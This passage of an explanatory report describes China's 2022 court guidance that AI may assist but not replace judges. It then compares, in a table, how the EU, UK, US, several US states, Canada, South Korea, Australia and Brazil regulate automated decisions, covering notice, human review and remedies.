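In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told judges that AI may assist them but must not replace them in deciding cases, and that they remain responsible for their rulings. People in a case can also decline help from the court's AI. The rules bar fully automated verdicts, but they do not specify how much weight a judge may give an AI's suggestion, so they guard less clearly against over-reliance.

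### The rules compared

The table includes the EU and UK rules from the previous section. Colorado's entry describes the act itself, although the court order has limited its enforcement.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the rules | Duty to inform | Human role | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A solely automated decision with a serious effect; for most consumer loans, any automated processing in the assessment | Explain the logic; lenders must also say how to contest a refusal | Human intervention on request | Contest the decision, complain to a regulator or go to court |
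| UK | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Give information about the decision | Human intervention on request | Contest the decision, complain to the regulator or go to court |
| US, credit | Refusal of credit, however the lender decided | Give specific reasons, or say that she can ask for them | None required | Dispute errors in a credit report; sue over violations |
| US, federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect | Depends on the agency and programme | Trained oversight | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |
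| Colorado | Software materially influences a covered decision | Notice beforehand; description of its role within 30 days of an adverse decision | Review on request, if commercially reasonable | Correct data and seek reconsideration; only the attorney general can enforce the act |
| California | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice beforehand; explanation on request | A qualifying reviewer takes the decision outside the rules | Opt out, or appeal to a person |
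| Canada, federal departments | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | Notice and explanation, with more at higher levels | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Whatever means of challenge the department must offer |
| South Korea | High-impact AI; separately, fully automated decisions | Notice beforehand; explanation where possible | People supervise high-impact systems | Refuse some automated decisions; ask for an explanation |
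| Australia | A program makes, or substantially and directly contributes to, a significant decision | General description in a privacy policy | None required by the new duty | Complain to the privacy regulator |
| Brazil | A solely automated decision that affects someone's interests | Explain the criteria on request | None required outside the courts | A review, which may be automated |
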